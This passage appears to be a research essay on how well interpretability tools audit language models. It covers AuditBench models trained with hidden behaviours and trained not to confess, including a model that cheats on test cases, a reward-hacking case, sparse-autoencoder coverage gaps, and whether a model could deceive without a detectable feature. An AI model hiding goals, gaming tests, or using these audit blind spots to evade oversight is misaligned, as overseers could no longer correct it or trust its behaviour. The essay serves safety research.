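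A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the team ran many in parallel and had another process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success. This is some of the best evidence that looking inside a model can help an investigator. But the researchers had also used this audit while developing the agents, so the success rates may be lower on a new case.

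A company could give its own auditors the training data, but an outside auditor might not have it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the same model with a tool that does not use a dictionary of features. One language model describes in words the target model's activity on a token, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Agents with this tool found the cause of the misbehaviour more often than agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data.

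With this method, the investigator chooses which tokens to describe instead of choosing features. The descriptions can also contain false details. If a passage mentions a dynasty, for example, the description might name a king who isn't in the passage. The investigator therefore looks for themes that recur over several tokens and checks them in other ways.

### AuditBench

One model with one hidden goal cannot show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore created 56 models, first released in February 2026. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The team also trained every model not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one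 for the rest.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. The team ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The figures below come from the corrected version of the study, for which the researchers retrained the models affected by an error in some of the training data and repeated the experiments.

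To choose features, the team ran each model on 50 general prompts, such as "What is your goal?", and recorded the 50 most active features on every token. If prompts averaged 20 tokens, this would give 50,000 entries per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 then removed features whose labels described grammar or other low-level patterns, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the remaining features on each token fitted a common theme. The team discarded tokens that scored below 0.4, a cut-off they chose using 12 of the 56 models.

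Some filtering of this kind is hard to avoid because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them irrelevant to safety, as Der, Kamath and Thompson note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They tried averaging the model's activity over a whole message before looking for features. A language model rated the resulting features better than ordinary ones as a full description of a message 77% of the time. But the averaged features were worse for telling one message from nine others, with 74% correct compared with 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses specific words and phrases.

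The features in *AuditBench* helped very little, however the researchers had trained the model. The table shows average success rates for some of the other tools.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many questions with the start of the answer already written | 51.6% |
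| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools each use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once, and return all the replies. None of them examines the internals of the model being tested. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often ignored the tool, or used it to start answers with words the tested model would probably have written anyway.

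Features did help the agent with one of a group of models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with the features, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that wrote many prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

In another case, the features were relevant but the agent failed to use them. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the listed test cases. The features included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not test for this kind of cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool supplies good evidence but doesn't help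 the investigator reach the right answer. A selector with high recall can therefore be of little practical use.

*AuditBench* tests only one way of selecting features, which is to rank them by activity. This is probably not the best way, since activity was a poor guide to features' effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The general prompts may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in certain situations. The feature tool did not compare the altered model with the original Llama, although this should work well for a behaviour that researchers have just added. None of the tools gave the agent randomly chosen features, so the results cannot separate the benefit of the selection from the benefit of seeing any labels at all. Because every model had a planted behaviour, the success rates do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

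### Planted faults and faults from ordinary training

Planted behaviours let researchers count what a tool misses, repeat the same investigation and compare tools on equal terms. Negative results also carry some weight, because a tool that cannot find a fault planted with a short, narrow course of training may well have trouble finding one that developed gradually during ordinary training.

Success with a planted fault is harder to interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, which may make the fault unusually easy to find. Their results also depended heavily on how they trained the models. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs when a model had learned its behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing. When a model had learned its behaviour from conversations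 and had the stronger training, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Results that differ this much between two ways of planting the same behaviours are not a reliable guide to faults that nobody planted.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested tools on behaviour that language models had developed by themselves. They looked for surprising answers to real users' prompts and changed the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a function that produced random numbers. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The misleading names were evidently a large part of the cause.

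The team then showed another language model the original conversation and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. They already knew the answer because they had run the changed prompt. The predicting model could request information about the first model's internal activity up to five times. With sparse autoencoders, each request returned the 15 most active features, with their labels, on up to 32 tokens.

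The features did not improve the predictions, and neither did two other tools, including the natural language autoencoders that had helped with the hidden goal. This held for Gemma and a smaller Qwen model, and with predicting models from three companies. The tools improved some answers, but these gains were offset by cases where the tools missed the relevant information or were misleading. They usually showed both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other.

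This test has limits. The conversation often contains good clues to the cause of a mistake, which leaves less for an internal tool to add, and none of the models was trying to hide anything. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the predicting model from using steering or ablation, which would have let it come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The results therefore count against reading a list of active features, but not against using the list to choose which features to test.

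Features can still lead researchers to problems that nobody planted. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for changes in language-model agents during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The researchers grouped related features into hypotheses about what the agents had learned, and found an unexpected case of reward hacking. In an automated check, 90% of the grouped features tracked significant changes. But in two studies with human users, even features that seemed interesting and helpful could be worse than useless, although some of the hypotheses did help with predictions.

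## What a list of features leaves out

A selector can find only what is on the list. If a model represents some kind of fraud internally but the dictionary has no feature for it, no ranking by label, effect or difference will bring that feature to the top. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant concepts in a network that have a feature in the dictionary. Recall is the share of the relevant features in the dictionary that a selector finds. If each concept has one feature, then

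share of relevant concepts found = coverage × recall

Suppose a model represents 100 concepts that matter, the dictionary has features for 60 of them, and a selector finds 80% of those 60. The researcher then finds 48 of the 100 concepts, and even a perfect selector would find only 60. A test that counted only the features in the dictionary would put recall at 80% and would not reveal that 40 concepts were missing.

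### Two kinds of inventory

A disassembler works from the program's own bytes. Unless the program is packed, the file contains nearly all the code that the processor will run, so the disassembler can list nearly all of it. It may put the start of a function in the wrong place or mistake data for instructions, but the bytes are still in the file, so an analyst can see that a stretch of them belongs to no function and look at it.

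The features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues point out, so researchers estimate them with a dictionary, a second network that approximates the first. A dictionary built with 81,920 entries will have that many whatever it failed to learn, so a missing concept leaves no visible gap. To find a gap, someone has to think of a concept, confirm that the original network has learned it, and then look for a matching feature in the dictionary.

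### London boroughs and chemical elements

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared what Claude 3 Sonnet knew about London's boroughs with the features they could find for them. The model could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. To look for a concept's feature, the team gave the model a prompt that named the concept, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description was specific to the concept. Even in the largest dictionary, with 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true share could be higher, because the search stopped at five features and relied on machine-written descriptions.

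Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. The team checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Elements that people often write about almost always had a feature, while obscure ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below

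1 / number of alive features

For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million alive features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features, 83 times as many. If 65% of features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, researchers would have to train about 2.9 billion features to get a billion alive ones. One person would need about 83,000 years to study the alive ones at ten minutes each. The training text would have to grow too. If a concept must appear 1,000 times in the training text for a dictionary to learn it, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens requires a trillion tokens.

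This is an extrapolation from three dictionaries for one layer of one model. Templeton and colleagues chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, and counted how often each one appeared by searching for its word. No single word expresses an unusual way of hiding a mistake from a user, so nobody knows where that concept would fall on the curve.

Building ever more complete dictionaries is no longer Anthropic's main goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus on understanding models fully by breaking them into readable components. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety within 18 months, such as tracing the causes of particular incidents.

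### Why training favours common concepts

The link with frequency follows from what a dictionary learns to do. Its training reduces the average squared error over all tokens. Suppose a concept adds an arrow of length s to the model's activity on a share p of tokens, and no existing feature points in that direction. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, a new feature for the concept reduces the average error by about

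p × s²

A concept present on one token in a thousand counts a million times as much in training as an equally strong one present on one token in a billion. Because the number of features is limited, training uses them for common concepts. The training formula doesn't account for how much harm a concept could do.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. They trained four common sparse autoencoder designs on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000.

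All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally look respectable, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on every sample, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Features were missed even when none were rare. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered three. Real features are unlikely to point in random directions or occur independently of one another, so these figures do not carry over to language models. But the test shows that good reconstruction does not prove good coverage.

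### Scores that say little about coverage

Other common scores have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B under restrictions. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for the quality of their machine labels, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers. A dictionary can evidently do well on all these tests without having learned the directions the model uses.

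Large dictionaries match some concepts by luck, which inflates a seemingly more direct measure, the number of concepts with a matching feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) measured how well features matched labelled attributes of birds in photographs. The matching score of an untrained dictionary rose steadily as its size increased from 128 to 4,096 features, so the researchers subtract the untrained score from the trained one. They also found that, as with the missing boroughs, the dictionary had no feature for purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the photographs.

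*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries of features with the model activity they came from. The model, AlphaEarth, summarises places on the Earth's surface as lists of numbers. The paper counts a class of place as covered if at least one number or feature distinguishes it from other places, by a lenient standard. The original numbers covered 151 of 159 classes. The trained dictionaries covered between 111 and 146, and an untrained one the same size as the largest covered 120. Translating the numbers into features therefore lost some classes that a single number had distinguished.

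### Activity that no feature accounts for

The model's activity x is the sum of the reconstruction x̂ and a remainder. The remainder has no features, so it has no labels and never appears in a ranking of features. In Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries, it accounted for up to 35% of the variance. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) reports that replacing one layer's activity with the reconstruction from one of the best dictionaries of the time typically made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

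More recent dictionaries can report much better figures, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how misleading these can be. Many language models produce a few enormous values on certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These values are largely the same whatever the text is about, yet they can put almost all the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reproduces it almost perfectly, then

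unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

Suppose 99% of the variance lies in one dominant direction, and a dictionary captures that direction fully but misses 30% of the rest. It misses only 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%, of the total, so the researcher reports that it explains 99.7% of the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction.

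Removing the dominant direction before training a dictionary, then adding it back afterwards, cut the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other models tested, the improvement was between 0.8% and 4.9%. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and a larger one would miss less. In Google's *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was about twice the overall unexplained share.

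The dominant direction can also distort a ranking of features by effect. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a dictionary trained from another random start. Each dictionary had built the direction from a different set of features, and removing one feature unbalanced the rest. Researchers who shortlist features by ablation should therefore check whether the top ones only help rebuild this direction.

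Some of the leftover activity is probably meaningful, since earlier researchers found that a simple linear rule could predict much of it. A researcher can at least estimate how much an answer depends on it by treating the leftover as one more item in the attribution:

attribution of the leftover = ∇m · (x − x̂)

If the features' attributions add up to 3 and the leftover activity has an attribution of 2, then 40% of the estimated effect comes from activity that nobody can look up in the list of features. The correction terms in Anthropic's attribution graphs represent this leftover activity, and in the password-stealing example they hid the reason for the refusal.

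### General features with hidden exceptions

A feature in the dictionary can also stay off in some of the cases its label covers because a more specific feature activates instead. Korznikov et al. and Shi et al. both list this fault, known as *feature absorption*, among the documented failures of sparse autoencoders.

Suppose a model has one direction for birds and another, at right angles to it, for penguins. Text about a penguin adds one unit of each. A dictionary could represent this with a bird feature and a penguin feature, each with an activity of 1, for a sparsity penalty proportional to 2. If the penguin feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same reconstruction alone, with an activity of √2 and a penalty proportional to about 1.41. Training therefore pushes the dictionary toward the second arrangement, in which the bird feature fires on every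 bird except penguins. Limiting the number of active features has a similar effect, because the second arrangement uses one feature instead of two.

The examples on the bird feature's page would not show the exception, and a feature for deception could likewise fail to activate on one common kind of deception. Absorption may be one reason some well-labelled features missed at least half of the similar passages in the sensitivity tests by Tian and colleagues, though the researchers did not investigate the cause.

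Searching for nearby features can help. In the example, the penguin feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the bird direction, so it would stand out among the bird feature's neighbours. A researcher who wanted to monitor all birds could then watch both features. For a real concept such as deception, they could also write examples of every kind they can think of and note which ones don't activate the general feature.

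### One concept spread over many features

Absorption leaves gaps in what one feature covers, while splitting divides a concept among several features. Templeton and colleagues found a single "San Francisco" feature that became eleven in a larger dictionary. If the eleven shared the cases equally and never overlapped, a researcher who found only one of them would catch about 9% of mentions of the city.

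Splitting also distorts recall. A dictionary might have 100 relevant features, of which 60 are fragments of one concept and the other 40 each represent a different concept. A selector that finds only the 60 fragments has 60% recall but has found only one of the 41 concepts. For safety work, grouping the features first and counting the groups would be better, although someone then has to decide how similar two features must be to belong together.

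Larger dictionaries split features that smaller ones already had, but they also add features for things the smaller ones missed. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in their two larger dictionaries with no counterpart nearby in the smallest. The number of features therefore does not show how much of the growth is new coverage and how much is splitting.

### Concepts expressed by several features together

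A dictionary may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary might represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. The two firing together would be enough to identify the city. Some of the missing London boroughs may be represented in the same way.

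*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) offers some evidence that a concept can need a combination of features. The study looked for the features that best picked out each of 15 concepts: ten kinds of object in photographs and the five possible star ratings in Yelp reviews. In dictionaries of the older ReLU type, a combination of features did better than any single feature for 13 of the 15 concepts. But when the search also included TopK dictionaries, a single TopK feature gave the best result for 12 of the 15. So how often a concept needs a combination depends partly on the design of the dictionary.

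Combinations of features can represent concepts that have no feature of their own, which is a good answer to the objection that the dictionary has lost information. But they help little in choosing what to label. A researcher who has examples of a concept can find its combination by training a classifier on all the features, but someone browsing the labels to see what a model contains has no examples to start from. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, and the pair "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" doesn't stand out unless someone is already looking for New York City.

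### Dictionaries trained for one subject

Researchers can also make a concept less rare by training the dictionary on text where it appears more often. Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of text about laboratory safety. If the 2024 relationship held for a dictionary trained only on the laboratory text, the concept would have an even chance of getting its own feature with about 100,000 alive features instead of a billion. One person would still need about eight years to study that many features, but a selector would have far fewer to search.

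Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude's own training data, so they could not tell whether a concept had to be common in the dictionary's text or in Claude's to get a feature. If a concept was so rare in the model's training that the model represents it only faintly, adding examples to the dictionary's training text might not help.

The published evidence is limited. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a dictionary of features for Meta's Llama 3 8B after trying several combinations of data. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations, produced the most effective features for chat applications. This result supports matching the text to the intended use, but it does not establish how many rare concepts the dictionary gained or how many it lost from other subjects.

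A targeted dictionary also requires the researcher to choose the subject in advance. It would suit a company that wants to monitor questions about dangerous chemistry. But in a search for unknown faults, training the dictionary on one subject could worsen its coverage of every other subject.

### Going back to neurons

The autumn 2026 arguments about neurons bear on coverage because a model's neurons can be listed exactly, without estimation. Many neurons can go negative as well as positive, and each sign of a neuron's activity is called a *pole*. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that start by detecting one pattern and extend to related ones during training. One neuron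 first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Tigges and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each run of the model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time, but the passages used for comparison were random text, which makes the task fairly easy.

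Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. These objections are compatible with the new measurements, because a single neuron's role can be clear while the computation that thousands of neurons carry out together remains obscure.

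A list of neurons would remove several of the gaps described above. Each neuron in an MLP block adds its activity aᵢ times a fixed list of numbers vᵢ to the model's running activity, so in models such as Llama

output of the block = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

This equation is exact, with no remainder, and it doesn't depend on a second training process, which could learn a bird feature that excludes penguins. Everyone who studies the model also gets the same list. In these respects, the list resembles a disassembler's list of functions. It still omits the attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind.

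A complete list of neurons can still leave out concepts. When Cammarata trained smaller versions of an image model, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular kinds. A language model may have no neuron for a particular London borough and instead represent it through neurons for London, local government and nearby places. A researcher with a complete list of neurons could then search the labels and not find the borough.

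The list would also remain too long to read. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, or 14,336 in each of 32 layers. One person would need about 38 years to study them at ten minutes each, and twice as long to study the two poles separately. A random sample of 40 would cover 0.009% of them. That is a far larger share than 40 features from a dictionary of 12 million, but this is a small model, and a researcher would still need a way to choose which neurons to study.

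The results so far suggest that selecting neurons can be worthwhile. When Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons therefore offer a starting point to a team with no labelled examples, though a team with plenty would still do better to train a classifier for detection.

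## Whether partial labelling can support a safety claim

Someone who has labelled part of a network might claim that the network contains a dangerous mechanism, that certain features drive an observed behaviour, or that no dangerous mechanism remains. The table shows what each claim needs and how much it depends on the unlabelled features.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do the unlabelled features matter? |
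|---|---|---|
| A dangerous mechanism exists | One confirmed example | No |
| Certain features drive a known behaviour | Experiments that change those features and measure the behaviour | Partly, because other features may drive it too |
| No dangerous mechanism remains | A good reason to think the search missed nothing | Yes, the claim is mostly about them |

A label alone doesn't confirm a dangerous mechanism. Templeton and colleagues were not surprised to find features for betrayal and flattery in Claude 3 Sonnet, because its training data surely included countless stories about both, and they thought it more important to learn when such features activate. When they raised a feature for backdoors, Claude wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it, which showed that the model could write a backdoor and that raising this feature could make it do so. But when they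 raised a feature for hatred to 20 times its normal maximum, Claude alternated between racist rants and attacks on itself, and they caution that this does not show what it would say in normal use. To show convincingly that a feature contributes to harm, researchers would also need to find it active at its ordinary strength while the model did harm, and show that switching it off reduced the harm.

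Confirming the mechanism behind a dangerous behaviour would be valuable even if nobody had labelled anything else in the model, because it would be definitive evidence that the danger is real, at least in that model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that the opacity of AI models makes it hard to find such evidence, and also hard to rule out dangerous behaviour.

Partial labelling can also support modest claims about the causes of a known behaviour. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu held back 20 features during fine-tuning, misalignment fell by 93%, but with longer training it returned through other features. The experiment supports the claim that the 20 features contributed to the misalignment, but not that they were its only cause.

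Sam Marks, who worked on Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, thinks most of interpretability's value lies in controlling what a model relies on when no data can isolate it. One example is a classifier that guesses people's occupations from their biographies and uses gender as a shortcut. Researchers who can recognise the gender features can switch them off, even without examples that separate gender from occupation. Deleting gendered words also turned out to work well, so Marks concedes that the task was easier than it had seemed. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team could put the same effort into creating better data.

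### Why one malicious function is enough

An analyst who confirms that one function encrypts a victim's files and sends the key to an attacker can call the program malicious without reading the rest. The analyst may read on to recover the files or find the attacker's server, but this will not change the verdict.

Confirming that a program is malicious usually requires reading its code. When Sava and colleagues gave a language model only information about each file, such as its imports and sections, the model identified just one of 100 malicious programs as malicious. It marked the other 99 as suspicious, along with 46 of 100 harmless programs.

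Clearing a program is harder than escalating it because the harmful code could be in any function the analyst hasn't read. Wrongly clearing a file is also harder to correct than wrongly escalating one, because a cleared file leaves the queue and nobody looks at it again, while an escalated file goes to another person who can clear it. The instructions in *TRIAGE-CPG* tell the model that a failed search for a capability does not prove the capability is absent, and that it needs to have inspected the code likely to run before it can be confident that a program is benign.

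The final test included 300 malicious and 300 harmless programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared 349 programs, of which 68, or about one in five, were malicious. DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared only 10 malicious programs, but it also cleared only 100 harmless ones and would have sent the other 200 on for more work or called them malicious. In practice, malware rarely makes up half of incoming files, so a smaller share of the cleared files would be malicious. If one incoming file in 20 were malicious, malware would make up about 1.3% of the files Gemini cleared and about 0.5% of those DeepSeek cleared.

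Shortening the queue can also let malware through. Sava and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash review the 44 programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro had marked as suspicious. This cut the queue to 35, but two of the programs Flash cleared were malicious.

A developer that approves a model for release after finding nothing wrong is in a similar position to an analyst clearing a file. The developer can keep monitoring the model in use, which an analyst normally cannot do with a cleared file, but it has to decide whether to release the model without having examined most of its features.

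### The hope of checking every feature

The idea that a list of features could show a network to be safe predates the large dictionaries. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, wrote *Interpretability*, a call for research proposals, in 2021. In it, he distinguished known safety problems from unknown ones and hoped that auditors could learn to catch problems nobody had anticipated.

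*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that a complete set of features might help researchers support the claim that a model will never lie or manipulate people. Ordinary tests measure a model's average performance on a set of inputs, but "never" covers every input, including kinds the developers didn't think of. With a complete set of features, a researcher could go through the list and so cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense". Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

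This plan became known as *enumerative safety*. Marks describes it as interpretability that is exhaustive and very faithful to the model's underlying computation. A complete list would need no selectors, and it would leave no unlabelled features to worry about. Someone who has labelled only part of a network needs a longer argument:

1. Dangerous behaviour depends on a limited set of features.
2. The dictionary contains those features.
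3. The selectors find them.
4. Their labels are right, so that a reader recognises a dangerous feature on seeing it.
5. The unlabelled features are harmless, or any harm they do would reveal itself in some other way.

The number of features is a weaker objection to full enumeration than it was in 2023. Olah hoped that features would fall into families, such as one feature for each well-known person, and so be understandable in the way a large but orderly database is. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is otherwise pessimistic, allowed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that large numbers of AI researchers might one day inspect every feature in detail. At the 2026 prices given earlier, agents could already write and test a label for each of 12 million features for at most $1.5 million. Whether that would establish safety depends on the list of features and the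 labels.

### Danger without a feature of its own

Lewis Smith, also of Google DeepMind, questioned the basis of this plan in a personal essay, *The Strong Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). Smith accepts that models represent many concepts as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way.

His main example comes from chess. A program that plays well must in some sense know how a knight moves. It might consult a part of itself that represents the rule, or it might have only many circuits and habits that together produce legal moves. In the second case, a search for a "knights move like this" feature would find nothing, even though the program always moves knights legally. Smith also points out that a feature might track something internal, like the counter in a program's loop. Such a feature would have a definite function, but the texts that activated it might have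 nothing obvious in common.

A model could deceive people without having a feature for deception. It might represent what a user believes, predict how the user will react to each possible answer, and choose the answer that best serves some goal. An honest tutor also needs to do the first two, and the goal may look innocent on its own.

The best reply is that the argument requires only that some feature involved in the behaviour would look wrong to a researcher or have a measurable effect, even if no feature represents deception itself. There is good evidence that this can happen. The "toxic persona" feature strongly affected many kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-4o, and a feature for internal conflicts affected a false claim by Claude. But in both cases the researchers started with misbehaviour they could see. These results make it plausible that a dangerous mechanism depends on a few features,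 but they don't show that every dangerous mechanism does.

### A dictionary without harmful intent

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and no way to tell whether they had found them all. They thought they were probably short by orders of magnitude. They expected that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training the model did.

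One reason for this belief is that the model's knowledge includes many facts for which nobody has found a feature. Smith objects that the missing features may not exist, because some of this knowledge may be tacit in the sense described above. If Smith is right, the dictionary is less incomplete than it seems, but even a complete one would leave out part of the model's knowledge.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested dictionaries on a concept that matters for safety, namely whether a user intends harm. They used Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, and some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as a word count. The final test used new collections of prompts, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks, so a classifier that had learned only the quirks of the training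 prompts would do badly.

The team compared classifiers that used the dictionary's features with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that works directly on the model's activity.

- The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of prompt.
- The best single feature could not even separate the training prompts.
- About 20 features together could separate them, but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt.
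- Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The model's activity therefore contained the information, but no single feature captured it. The team could not tell whether the dictionary had missed a concept the model uses, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe had combined many other concepts.

Marks disputes that this tests completeness, arguing that even a perfect dictionary might not yield classifiers that generalise better than a linear probe, because nothing guarantees that a classifier works best when it depends on only a few concepts. That is a fair objection to the comparison with 20 features, but it does not explain another of the team's results. A linear probe trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activity, with no limit on the number of features, also did significantly worse on the new prompts,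 so the dictionary had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

A team worried about harmful intent can use the linear probe and ignore the dictionary, but a probe needs examples of what it is meant to detect, so it works only for dangers that someone has already thought of. A dictionary may also miss the dangers no one has thought of. Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on realistic artificial data, and most recovered fewer than a tenth of the true features.

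### What an empty search is worth

Even an imperfect search provides some evidence of safety when it finds nothing. If p is the chance of a fault before the search, and r is the chance that the search would find the fault if there was one, then

chance of a fault after finding nothing = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10% and r, the recall, is 80%. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a fault, and the search finds the fault in 80 of them. That leaves 20 faulty models and 900 sound ones, so a model in which the search finds nothing still has a 20/920, or about 2.2%, chance of having a fault. This assumes that the search never reports a fault in a sound model, which is reasonable if someone confirms each finding.

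Cutting the risk from 10% to 2.2% is a real gain, although one model in 46 would still have a fault. The gain depends on recall, which nobody has measured for faults that developed in ordinary training. If recall were 42%, the success rate of the pooled agents in Anthropic's hidden-objective audit, the risk would fall only to about 6%. To be found, a fault must depend on recognisable features, and those features must be in the dictionary, be selected for labelling and get the right label. If each of these four conditions has a 90% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, overall recall is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and a search that finds nothing would leave a risk of about 3.7%.

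More searches reduce the risk less if they miss the same faults. If two searches with 80% recall miss faults independently, both will miss only 4% of them, and the risk falls to 0.44%. But selectors that use the same dictionary will all miss whatever it leaves out. The table compares independent searches with searches that all miss the same 15% of faults. In both cases, each search has 80% recall on its own.

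| Searches that found nothing | Risk left if misses are independent | Risk left if 15% of faults are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.44% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 1.6% |

With the shared blind spot, the second search reduces the risk a little and the next three barely reduce it. Further searches of the same kind could never bring it below 1.6%.

A search can also look more complete than it is when two selectors miss the same kinds of feature. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and a researcher could estimate the number of dangerous features the same way. If one selector finds 30 and another finds 20, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. The two have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain to be found. But if both selectors miss the same kinds of feature,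 the estimate leaves those features out, and the true number remaining is higher.

It is therefore better to add a search that fails for different reasons, such as a test of the model's behaviour or a probe that doesn't use the dictionary. Nanda similarly argues for keeping interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its errors may be only weakly related to those of behavioural tests. A system under pressure to look harmless may defeat any fixed rule for choosing what to label, so *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* presents auditing before release as useful only while the system is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

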